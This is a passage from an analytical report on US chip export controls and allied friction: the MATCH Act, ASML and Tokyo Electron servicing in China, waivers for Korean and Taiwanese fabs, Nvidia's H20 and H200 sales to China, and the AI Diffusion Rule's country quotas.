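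Washington had obtained this outcome partly by threatening a harsher measure. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials had told allies the United States might use the foreign direct product rule if Tokyo Electron and ASML kept giving China access to advanced technology. Instead, the exemption let the Japanese and Dutch governments keep control over their own exporters as long as they restricted roughly what Washington restricted, which is close to the bargain Wolf and Weinstein had proposed for a successor to COCOM.

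At first the bargain seemed to work. The Dutch government announced further controls on measuring equipment in January 2025, about six weeks after the exemption. It may have planned them anyway, but the exemption clearly didn't lead it to ease its controls. American toolmakers had more reason to feel cheated, because their government had exempted their competitors.

### Who lost sales

In autumn 2022 the American companies estimated what the new rules would cost them. Applied Materials expected to lose up to $2.5 billion of sales in its next financial year, Lam $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023, and KLA $600 million to $900 million. Their combined losses could reach $5.9 billion.

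The loss hardly showed in the totals. Applied Materials sold about $7.2 billion of goods and services to China in its 2023 financial year, the same as the year before, because Chinese factories that made older kinds of chip bought more. Then sales rose at all five companies, as their annual reports show:

| Company | China's share of sales, 2022 | China's share of sales, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | 14% | 36% |
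| Tokyo Electron | About 25% | Over 40% |
| Applied Materials | 28% | 37% |
| Lam Research | 31% | 42% |
| KLA | 29% | 43% |

ASML's sales to China grew by about 250%, from €2.9 billion to €10.2 billion, while Applied Materials' sales there grew by about 40%, to $10.1 billion. The comparison is rough because the companies' financial years end at different times. Much of ASML's growth came from filling old Chinese orders while other customers delayed theirs, and Chinese buyers were also stockpiling in case of further controls.

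In October 2025, a US House of Representatives committee that investigates competition with China found that Chinese customers had legally bought $38 billion of equipment from the five companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to Reuters. The committee also concluded that differences between the three countries' rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese companies that American toolmakers couldn't supply.

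So the American companies lost the additional sales they could have made under Dutch or Japanese rules, although their sales did not fall compared with their own past. Nobody can measure those lost sales precisely. This kind of loss is a good basis for a complaint of unfairness, because a company can see what its competitor earned and reasonably assume that it would have earned some of that itself.

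ASML's position has since weakened. Stanciuc notes that China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025, well above the share the company expects this year. Chinese stockpiling could not continue forever, and sales of equipment for AI chips were growing elsewhere, so the fall isn't good evidence that controls are hurting ASML.

### Who may repair the machines

Chipmaking machines need frequent adjustment, spare parts and software updates, so a government that controls servicing has some power over machines that China already owns. US rules issued in October 2022 restricted what US companies and citizens could do to support advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment was already there. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA withdrew engineers from the affected plants within days. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, but its other engineers could continue,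 and so could Tokyo Electron's.

This gap probably costs the American companies future machine sales as well as service fees, because a factory manager who has watched one supplier's engineers leave has good reason to buy the next machine from a supplier whose engineers stayed.

American officials first tried to close the gap by persuasion. In March 2024, Estevez said the United States was asking allies to stop servicing important equipment. In August, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government planned to limit ASML's repair work in China. Prime Minister Dick Schoof said the decision would take the company's economic interests into account. Two years later, the gap was still wide enough that Congress turned to legislation.

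### How the MATCH Act would work

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the bill with colleagues from both parties in April 2026. In the original text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), American officials would first have 60 days to list the equipment and the Chinese plants that need controls. Under the bill's definitions, both lists would be long:

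- Equipment would qualify if China and the other countries of concern don't make anything comparable in high volume. All immersion DUV machines would be on the list "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up one layer with the last, and American rules had used it to separate controlled models from uncontrolled ones.
- A foreign machine would come within American control if it had any American content at all, or if it contained chips presumably made with American technology.
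- The restricted plants would include those making advanced chips, and also any plant that had ever belonged to SMIC, Huawei or several other named companies, whatever it produced.

Within 150 days of the bill becoming law, officials would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted matching controls, or name those that hadn't. They would then have to apply American controls to equipment from those countries, either directly or by restricting the American components inside it. Officials could delay this once, by up to 90 days, for an ally that was taking verifiable steps to comply. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the first deadline would fall on 30 May 2027.

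The April bill would have prohibited servicing at the restricted plants. Its definition of servicing included remote troubleshooting, software updates and training, so ASML couldn't have avoided the ban by keeping its engineers in the Netherlands.

A government that matched the American controls could get its exporters released from direct American control. If it later weakened its own rules, the United States would have to reimpose its controls within 60 days. The law would expire after five years.

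In June Baumgartner offered a softer version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026) extended the deadline to 240 days, changed "denial" to "presumption of denial", and required a licence for servicing instead of prohibiting it. It also listed ways to pressure allies, including removing existing licence exemptions for their equipment. The December 2024 exemption is an obvious candidate for removal.

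Under an exemption in both versions, officials could still license equipment for plants in China that already existed when the bill became law and belonged to companies from outside the countries of concern. This would mainly help the Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers whose earlier American waivers the next section discusses. ASML could therefore keep some business in China, although the bill would close most of the market to its immersion machines.

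### Fairness as a reason for coercion

Baumgartner's amendment makes the fairness complaint unusually explicit. Like the April bill, it calls for a "level global playing field". It would also forbid officials to use the delay "in a manner that would harm the technology leadership of United States companies" compared with allied ones. Under another clause, nothing in the law directs officials to impose unilateral controls if allied controls do not have the same practical effect. The drafters evidently feared that American companies would once again accept restrictions that their competitors escaped.

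But equal treatment can't be the bill's only aim. The simplest way to give American toolmakers the same opportunities as ASML and Tokyo Electron would be to relax the American rules, but the bill would tighten them by requiring the United States to include all listed American equipment in its countrywide controls. American companies could lose Chinese sales under a law that its supporters justify partly as a protection for them. The attention to immersion machines also suggests another aim, since no American company sells them. The bill's sponsors mainly want to stop China from making advanced chips, and the American companies' grievance gives them a further argument.

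That argument is stronger against Japan. The bill names cryogenic etching equipment, which uses very low temperatures to cut deep, narrow holes in memory chips. Lam has long led the market for such etching, and Tokyo Electron is trying to take business from it. Either lost sales or security concerns could therefore explain why the bill includes this equipment.

Unfairness was also not enough to get the bill through Congress. American toolmakers had been at a disadvantage since 2022, but *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) says the bill had looked unlikely to become law until a scandal at Nvidia in November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down for 11 days after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. Lawmakers from both parties then demanded tougher controls, and the Speaker of the House described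 a growing consensus, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Although the scandal concerned American chips rather than Dutch engineers' repairs to lithography machines, it probably helped the bill by making any restriction on China easier to pass.

The MATCH Act is a new kind of response by a dissatisfied member. Japan in 1934 and Britain in 1957 felt that a common rule disadvantaged them, but they could only withdraw or disregard it. The United States can instead take the exemption away from those who have it, because ASML and Tokyo Electron depend on American parts and technology. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the United States is behind and can reduce what the others earn. It would bear part of the cost, as people do when they punish free riders in experiments. ASML and Tokyo Electron are not free riders in the usual sense,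 though, because they have followed the rules that applied to them.

### The bill on 5 December 2026

By July, supporters were trying to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Leaders of both chambers eventually agreed. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026).

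The newspaper's sources expected the text within days. They said the servicing provisions were now milder. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines but would not face a complete ban. American officials would still have to negotiate with allies before imposing controls on those allies' companies. Both chambers must pass the defence bill and the president must sign it.

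Reiners points out that even then, the White House would have discretion over how aggressively to enforce the law, and that President Trump has tried to keep good relations with China's leader. That could spare ASML for a while, but its Chinese business would depend on the preferences of whoever was president.

### The Dutch campaign against it

Dutch ministers began lobbying early. According to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026), Sjoerdsma's June trip to Washington was the cabinet's second in a short period, and he seemed mainly irritated after meeting his American counterpart. Reiners mentions that even the Dutch royal family has lobbied against the bill. In September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten was still confident of a compromise, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026).

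The government spoke more bluntly as the bill became more likely to pass. Sjoerdsma told members of parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, Quell reported. Jetten planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami* (2026).

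Jetten criticised the bill again in Paris on 2 December, beside President Macron (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to American lawmakers the same week, arguing that the lawmakers risked undermining the technological advantage they wanted to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Jetten also announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

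Parliament's argument has some merit. Stanciuc reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said limiting sales would only make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and Chinese toolmakers already have strong reasons to develop their own machines. But a ban on servicing would also give Chinese factories a reason to buy domestic machines that are worse but can still be repaired.

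ASML could lose up to $9 billion of sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which cites the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. This is about as much as ASML sells to China in a year, so it is probably an upper limit, particularly if foreign-owned plants remain exempt and Washington permits some servicing.

Allied governments also have to consider how China might retaliate. Reiners thinks Beijing would readily make an example of the Netherlands if ASML stopped servicing machines in China. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had threatened economic retaliation if Japan tightened its equipment controls further, and that Toyota was worried about its supply of critical minerals. Even if an American law applied equally to all three countries' companies, the governments would therefore still face unequal risks.

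The European Union has become more suspicious of China's trade policy, but Reiners argues that European governments don't share Washington's wish to hold back Chinese AI. If so, the Dutch and American governments disagree about the purpose of the controls as well as their fairness, much as COCOM's members often did.

### Complaint without non-compliance

So far the allies have complained without loosening their controls. Each Dutch change since 2023 has added a licence requirement, and Japan extended its own list in 2024 to include some electron microscopes used to examine chips. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply chains, in June 2026, the same week that Sjoerdsma showed irritation in Washington. Martindale (2026) noted in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* that the tension over the MATCH Act remained.

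ASML's continued sales and repairs in China also do not count as non-compliance, because the Netherlands never agreed to prohibit everything that the United States prohibits, and the exemption of December 2024 left such decisions to the Dutch government. American critics can still fairly call the sales and repairs undercutting.

The Dutch government's motives are harder to separate, because it has objected both to American jurisdiction and to lost revenue. The change in the servicing rules from a ban to a licence requirement could help distinguish them. If the Dutch mainly fear lost business, they should object much less to the licence requirement, provided that Washington grants licences freely. If they mainly object to American jurisdiction, they should object almost as much to asking Washington for permission to repair a Dutch machine. Their complaints grew louder after Baumgartner offered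 the licence version in June, but that may be because the bill was becoming more likely to pass and would still stop most new sales.

If the bill becomes law, open defiance seems less likely than in the 1982 pipeline dispute. ASML makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego, and both versions of the bill would allow Washington to restrict such components. The Dutch government may well write matching controls itself, as it did for the two older models in 2024, so that ASML at least applies to The Hague for export licences. The coalition's rules would then be stricter and more equal, but a government that adopted them under threat would have little reason to enforce them eagerly or volunteer for the next restriction.

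## Exemptions for chipmakers and for Nvidia's sales to China

The United States gave the December 2024 exemption to governments with controls similar to its own, but it has also exempted particular companies from its chip controls. It let three Asian chipmakers bring American equipment into their plants in China, and it let Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, sell some of its chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia's sales are harder to explain to partners than the chipmakers' exemptions, because Washington loosened its own rules while asking partners to tighten theirs.

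### Waivers for Korean and Taiwanese plants

The Biden administration restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. By common estimates, South Korea's Samsung then made about 40% of its flash memory, which stores data in phones, at its plant in Xi'an, and SK Hynix, also South Korean, made about 40% of its DRAM, the working memory of computers, at its plant in Wuxi. TSMC of Taiwan had a smaller plant in Nanjing. The rules were aimed at Chinese chipmakers, but they would also have kept these foreign-owned plants from replacing their machines.

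Within days Washington gave the three companies a one-year exemption. In October 2023 it made the two Korean companies' exemptions indefinite by adding their plants to the validated end-user programme, and TSMC's plant got the same status in 2024. Under the programme, suppliers did not need a licence for each shipment, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explains in its revocation rule.

This exemption was granted to the buyer, so toolmakers from any country could profit from it. Rival chipmakers, particularly the American memory company Micron, were the companies with a commercial reason to object.

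On 29 August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the Korean exemptions at the end of the year, and it told TSMC the same a few days later. The change would put the companies "on par with their competitors", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, said the exemption programme had put American companies "at a competitive disadvantage" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

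The Bureau intended to license whatever the plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or better technology. That is a serious limit for memory makers, which cut costs by moving to denser designs every few years. The licensing backlog was another problem, with thousands of applications by American companies to export to China stuck for months, according to The Standard's *US makes it harder for SK Hynix Samsung to make chips*. In the same article, the historian Chris Miller warns that Chinese memory makers could take the Korean companies' business unless Washington also restricts the Chinese firms.

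The plants avoided that queue. One day before the old exemptions expired, American officials approved licences covering all of Samsung's and SK Hynix's equipment shipments for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments*. TSMC also received a licence. The companies now need Washington's approval every year.

### Reactions in Seoul and Taipei

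The South Korean government had lobbied hard for the exemptions. When they became indefinite in 2023, a senior presidential aide said the Korean chip industry's biggest trade problem was solved. After the US withdrew them in 2025, the trade ministry said it had stressed to Washington how much the global supply chain needed these plants to operate steadily, and would keep negotiating to limit the damage. Taiwan's economics ministry was calmer, pointing out that the Nanjing plant had only about 3% of TSMC's capacity.

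Each government's reaction roughly matched the amount of business at risk, as the lost-sales explanation predicts. Neither government is known to have relaxed any control in protest. However, the licences arrived before the plants ran short of anything, so how Seoul would have reacted to a real interruption is unknown.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after US export rules from 2022 and 2023 stopped it from selling faster chips there. The H20 stayed just under the limits on computing speed but had fast memory, which made it good at running trained models. The US government then reversed its policy on the H20 twice in four months.

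| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The United States requires licences for the H20, and Nvidia writes off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it can't sell |
| July 2025 | Nvidia says Washington has promised to grant the licences |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and its competitor AMD agree to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales |
| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government |
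| January 2026 | The Bureau begins to review H200 applications case by case |
| August 2026 | Beijing approves its first H200 deliveries |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 to China |

The revenue-sharing terms were legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids charging for licences. They also raised little money, since Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

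For the H200, the administration instead used a tariff, which taxed the chips as imports rather than exports. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia had to bring those bound for China into the United States first and pay 25% on them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The American government was now openly taking a share of the revenue from sales it permitted, whereas French officials in the 1970s could only suspect that Washington was using export controls for commercial advantage.

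The H200 was also a much larger concession than the H20, because it performs nearly seven times as many operations a second. Among other conditions, the Bureau required tests in the United States and limited sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers. AsiaOne reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler pressed his staff to approve the sales faster.

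In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent receive some. Each company's American license probably allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

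Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. AsiaOne reports that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

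The H200 is rated at roughly 10^15 operations a second, like the H100. Running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, as assumed earlier for training compute, 10,000 of these chips could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, and 600,000 about 2 × 10^27. By November the Chinese government was therefore keeping far more computing power out of mainland China than the American exemption had let in.

In early December the American licensing policy was still in place, but Nvidia was not shipping any chips under it. The policy still drew criticism in Congress. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of boosting profits at the expense of national security and asked "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate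 Banking Committee* (2026).

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries, many of them in Southeast Asia. American rules generally did not prevent this.

The Bureau restricted this access in mid-November 2026. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) dates the new rules to the day before Kress's announcement. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rules took effect on 19 November and require licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now, if it loses this access completely.

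The rule makes American policy more consistent in one way, since Chinese companies had been able to rent chips in Malaysia that Washington restricted in China. But it also moves part of the cost to other countries, whose data centres may lose Chinese customers while Nvidia keeps its permission to sell directly to China. Their governments could reasonably complain about that.

### What allied officials have said

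The clearest allied complaint about Nvidia's sales came from the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, during the parliamentary debate of 26 November on the MATCH Act. He objected that Washington wanted stricter controls from its partners while letting some advanced AI chips go to China. Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026) quotes him as saying, "That doesn't add up." The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that often reports quarrels between Washington and its allies, but it credits the quotation to the Dutch news agency ANP.

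This remark was unusual even for Sjoerdsma, whose main arguments in the debate were about jurisdiction and European industry. According to Stan's *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (2026), he said "We will not simply be told what to do" and warned that the bill could put Europe at an unacceptable disadvantage.

Other Dutch statements make the same objections without mentioning Nvidia:

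- In May, four months after the H200 decision, Sjoerdsma answered the eight written questions in Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma with the objections about jurisdiction and revenue described earlier.
- In June he said in Washington that export controls work best when countries cooperate out of conviction, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma hekelt plannen VS voor nieuwe exportbeperkingen ASML* (2026).
- On 26 November nearly every party in the debate backed a motion asking Congress not to pass the bill in its current form. As Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) describes it, the motion relied on the strictness of existing Dutch policy and the harm to both countries.

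The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, also focused on jurisdiction when he spoke in Beijing on 25 November, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, expressed serious concern about the bill five days later.

ASML (2025) had made a similar point a year before Sjoerdsma, in a written reply to the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur. It said that China could buy advanced chips from companies such as Nvidia as far as the American government allowed it. But ASML, as a company, was defending its own sales.

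One remark by a minister is weak evidence that Nvidia's exemption is driving allied resistance. It is less clear what Japanese, Korean and other European officials have said, especially in private. South Korea and Taiwan have a commercial reason to keep quiet, because SK Hynix supplies memory for Nvidia's chips and TSMC manufactures them.

### What the Dutch complaint suggests

Nvidia sells chips and ASML sells the machines that make them, so ASML does not directly lose orders when Nvidia sells to China. TSMC even uses ASML's machines to make the H200. If the Dutch government cared only about lost sales, Nvidia's exemption should not bother it, so it seems to be complaining out of resentment or to send a signal.

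The two markets are connected, however. Chinese AI chips compete with Nvidia's, and SMIC makes many of them on ASML's DUV machines. If the MATCH Act stopped China from making more of its own chips, Chinese companies would have more reason to buy Nvidia's, as long as both governments allowed it. Nvidia could then gain from the same restrictions that reduced ASML's sales. Sjoerdsma's reported remarks don't show that he had this in mind, but a Dutch official could object on purely commercial grounds to restricting ASML's sales to China while allowing Nvidia's.

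The signal explanation fits the wording of the complaint best. Anyone who says that American policy doesn't add up is questioning whether Washington believes its own account of the danger. If AI chips are safe enough to sell to Chinese data centres, a Dutch official may wonder why older chipmaking machines are too dangerous to repair.

But if the Dutch government had drawn this conclusion, it should have begun to relax its own controls, and it has not. The parliamentary motion even repeated that the Netherlands shares American security concerns about sensitive chip technology.

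Resentment fits the behaviour somewhat better, because Sjoerdsma was objecting to a double standard and the Dutch controls stayed in place. He complained nine days after Kress had said that shipments had stopped, so he seems to have cared more about the permission to sell than about how many chips reached China. But the Dutch had objected to American jurisdiction long before they mentioned Nvidia, so his remark looks partly like a pretext, or at least like a useful extra argument in a dispute that would have happened anyway.

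The remark resembles the British complaint about American wheat sales in 1982, which probably did not cause the defiance over the gas pipeline either.

The defence bill before Congress could distinguish between these motives, because lawmakers want to add both the MATCH Act and restrictions on AI chips to it. If both become law, Nvidia will lose much of its special treatment. A government that mainly resented the double standard should then become less hostile to the MATCH Act. I expect the Dutch government would remain almost as opposed, because Washington would still claim authority over ASML and ASML would still lose sales.

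### Do exemptions keep partners in the coalition?

The Korean exemptions are the most likely to have held the coalition together. Without them, the October 2022 controls would have damaged Korean plants almost as much as Chinese ones, and South Korea would have had little reason to help enforce the controls.

Washington got little further cooperation from South Korea in return for the exemptions. In April 2023 the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from taking over Micron's Chinese sales if Beijing banned Micron. China restricted Micron in May, and a Korean vice-minister said that the Korean companies would make their own decisions. Washington nevertheless made the two companies' exemptions indefinite that October.

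Critics in the Trump administration argued that the exemptions were unfair to American companies, and Seoul's restraint after August 2025 suggests that the exemptions were more generous than necessary. But South Korea depends on the United States for its defence, and Washington replaced the exemptions with annual licences instead of simply ending them. An ally less dependent on the United States might have reacted more strongly.

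This argument does not apply to Nvidia's exemption. The exemption benefits the leading state's own industry, and no ally had asked for it as a condition of staying in the coalition.

### Dependence on American chips

Huang argues that if Chinese developers can't buy American chips, they will build on Huawei's, and Huawei will grow strong in a protected market. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he sees licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put it more crudely in July 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

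This gives Washington an answer to Sjoerdsma. A government that wants China to remain a customer could sell it finished chips but refuse it the machines to make its own. The reasoning is coherent, as was the Reagan administration's distinction between wheat and gas, but it lets American exporters keep their sales while Washington asks European manufacturers to give up theirs.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes. He isn't a neutral critic, because Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. His policy would remove the double standard, but it wouldn't help ASML.

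China's actions in 2026 also weaken the case for keeping it dependent on American chips. Beijing limited imports of the H200 because it wanted Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. Requiring buyers to keep most of their chips abroad could let them use Nvidia's computing power while reserving much of the domestic market for Chinese manufacturers. Huang can fairly reply that years of American restrictions had already pushed Beijing towards this policy, but reopening sales did not reverse it.

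### Trading chips for minerals

The Trump administration also used the H20 to bargain over rare earths, metals used in motors, electronics and weapons. China dominates their processing, and in April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several of them. When the administration reversed its H20 decision in July, Lutnick said the change was part of an agreement on rare-earth magnets. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called the H20 controls a "negotiating chip".

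American manufacturers badly needed the magnets, and the H20 was not Nvidia's best chip, so the trade may have been sensible considered by itself. But it eased the dispute only briefly. In October, after the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced much broader controls on rare earths. China suspended the new controls only when Trump and Xi Jinping made another deal at the end of the month.

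For the coalition, the greater harm may be to American credibility. Once a treasury secretary has described a security control as something to bargain with, other governments have good reason to ask whether the next one is too. China has also threatened allies with retaliation over chip controls, as it did Japan in 2024, but those allies can't relax American rules to protect their own mineral supplies. The Dutch and Japanese governments could bargain only with their own controls, and the MATCH Act would direct Washington to replace those if they fell short of American ones.

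## Country quotas on AI chips and proposals to cap training compute

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It is the closest thing so far to a trial of compute limits by country. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would scrap the rule. Nobody had yet gone without chips because of a quota, so governments were reacting to their rank under the rule and to shortages they expected.

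### Three groups of countries

Eighteen partners could keep buying AI chips without a limit: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The White House (2025) said they protected technology well and had interests aligned with America's. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them. All other countries, about 120 according to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025), fell into a middle group.

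The favoured group included the countries that make the most important chips and chipmaking machines, but not Poland or Portugal, both members of NATO. An ally in the middle group could suspect that supplying chip technology mattered more to Washington than being an ally.

Each country in the middle group had an allowance of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The unit measures computing power, so a faster chip used more of the allowance. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* cites an estimate by the Swiss non-profit CH++ that the allowance equaled about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, but only about 16,500 of the newest chips. Officials would normally approve sales within the allowance and refuse any beyond it. Chips delivered before 2025 didn't count toward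 it.

A cluster of 50,000 H100s running for 100 days would perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations, under the assumptions used earlier for training compute. A country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could therefore have trained a very large model.

There were several ways to get more chips:

- Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could order the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.
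- A government that aligned its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with America's could double its country's allowance.
- A company that Washington approved as a "national" end user could install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in a country by 2027.
- A cloud company based in the United States or a favoured country could apply for "universal" status. It could then put up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the group, and up to 25% in all of them together.

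Chips that reached a country through the company routes did not count towards its allowance, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A country with two approved national companies could in theory have held 640,000 H100s on top of its allowance of 50,000. But the companies had to meet strict security standards and remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains, and their government needed an arrangement with Washington. If either government ended the arrangement, the companies could lose their approved status.

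The rule set out no way for countries in the middle group to move into the top one. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticised this omission, arguing that a promise of promotion would have given Washington more leverage and made poorer countries' exclusion look less permanent.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Officials would normally refuse a licence if the recipient was based outside the favoured group. Models with published weights were exempt, and the threshold for closed models would rise as published models improved.

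The United States set no limit on its own computing power and required American companies with universal status to keep at least half of theirs in the country. The rule therefore resembled an embargo with quotas more than an arms limit. No other country had agreed to it, so none could withdraw. A dissatisfied government could only complain, bargain or look for another supplier.

### Complaints from the middle group

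The European Union had ten members in the favoured group and 17 in the middle one. On the day of the announcement, the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry, warned of artificial divisions in the EU's single market. Members of the European Parliament made the same complaint, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Their worry had a practical basis, because the quotas would have given companies a reason to build large data centres in Germany, which was in the favoured group, rather than in Poland, which was in the middle one.

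Poland's deputy digital affairs minister, Dariusz Standerski, said in January that the country was using less than 10% of its chip limit, Notes from Poland (2025) reported. He thought the limit would not hold back Polish AI that year or the next but would be a problem in the long term. After Washington dropped the rule, the foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said the quota had been five times what Poland needed. "But we were annoyed there were some categories and groups," he added, according to the state news agency PAP in *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*.

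Few episodes in this history fit the resentment explanation better than this one. A quota five times larger than a country's needs doesn't restrict it for the moment, but Poland still lobbied against its quota for four months. Poland also had some material interest in opposing it, because demand for chips was growing quickly and investors might avoid a country that Washington had marked as less trustworthy. Sikorski was also speaking after he had got what he wanted, when it was easy to play down the stakes.

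Switzerland was in a similar position. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre already had 10,752 advanced Nvidia chips in its Alps supercomputer, and its associate director, Maria Grazia Giuffreda, told Swissinfo that this was enough for now. Giuffreda was concerned about a possible upgrade between 2028 and 2032, years for which Washington had not yet set allowances. CH++ thought the country's 20 largest companies could easily use about 60% of the quota. The economics minister, Guy Parmelin, found the categories hard to understand and asked whether they were meant to protect security or to slow Swiss development.

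Standerski also said the outgoing administration could not give a specific reason for Poland's rank, according to a Reuters story reposted on FroggyWeb. He saw "a big chance" of Poland moving into the top group. India and Israel complained about being excluded from that group too, the Carnegie Endowment noted. These governments mostly wanted a higher rank, much as the other naval powers had responded to Japan's extra battleship by asking for ships of their own.

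### The companies' campaign and the end of the rule

American companies had opposed the rule before the excluded governments saw it. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against it without success, according to Fortune (2025), and Nvidia earned more from chip sales abroad than at home. Finkle wrote in *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration’s Misguided ‘AI Diffusion’ Rule* that the company looked forward to a return to the first Trump administration's approach.

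In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), Microsoft asked Washington to drop the quantitative caps but keep the security standards for data centres. It argued partly on behalf of America's friends, describing Polish leaders who asked why they were in the second tier and warning that such countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft also had its own reasons to want the caps removed, since it was investing $700 million in Polish data centres and planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide that year.

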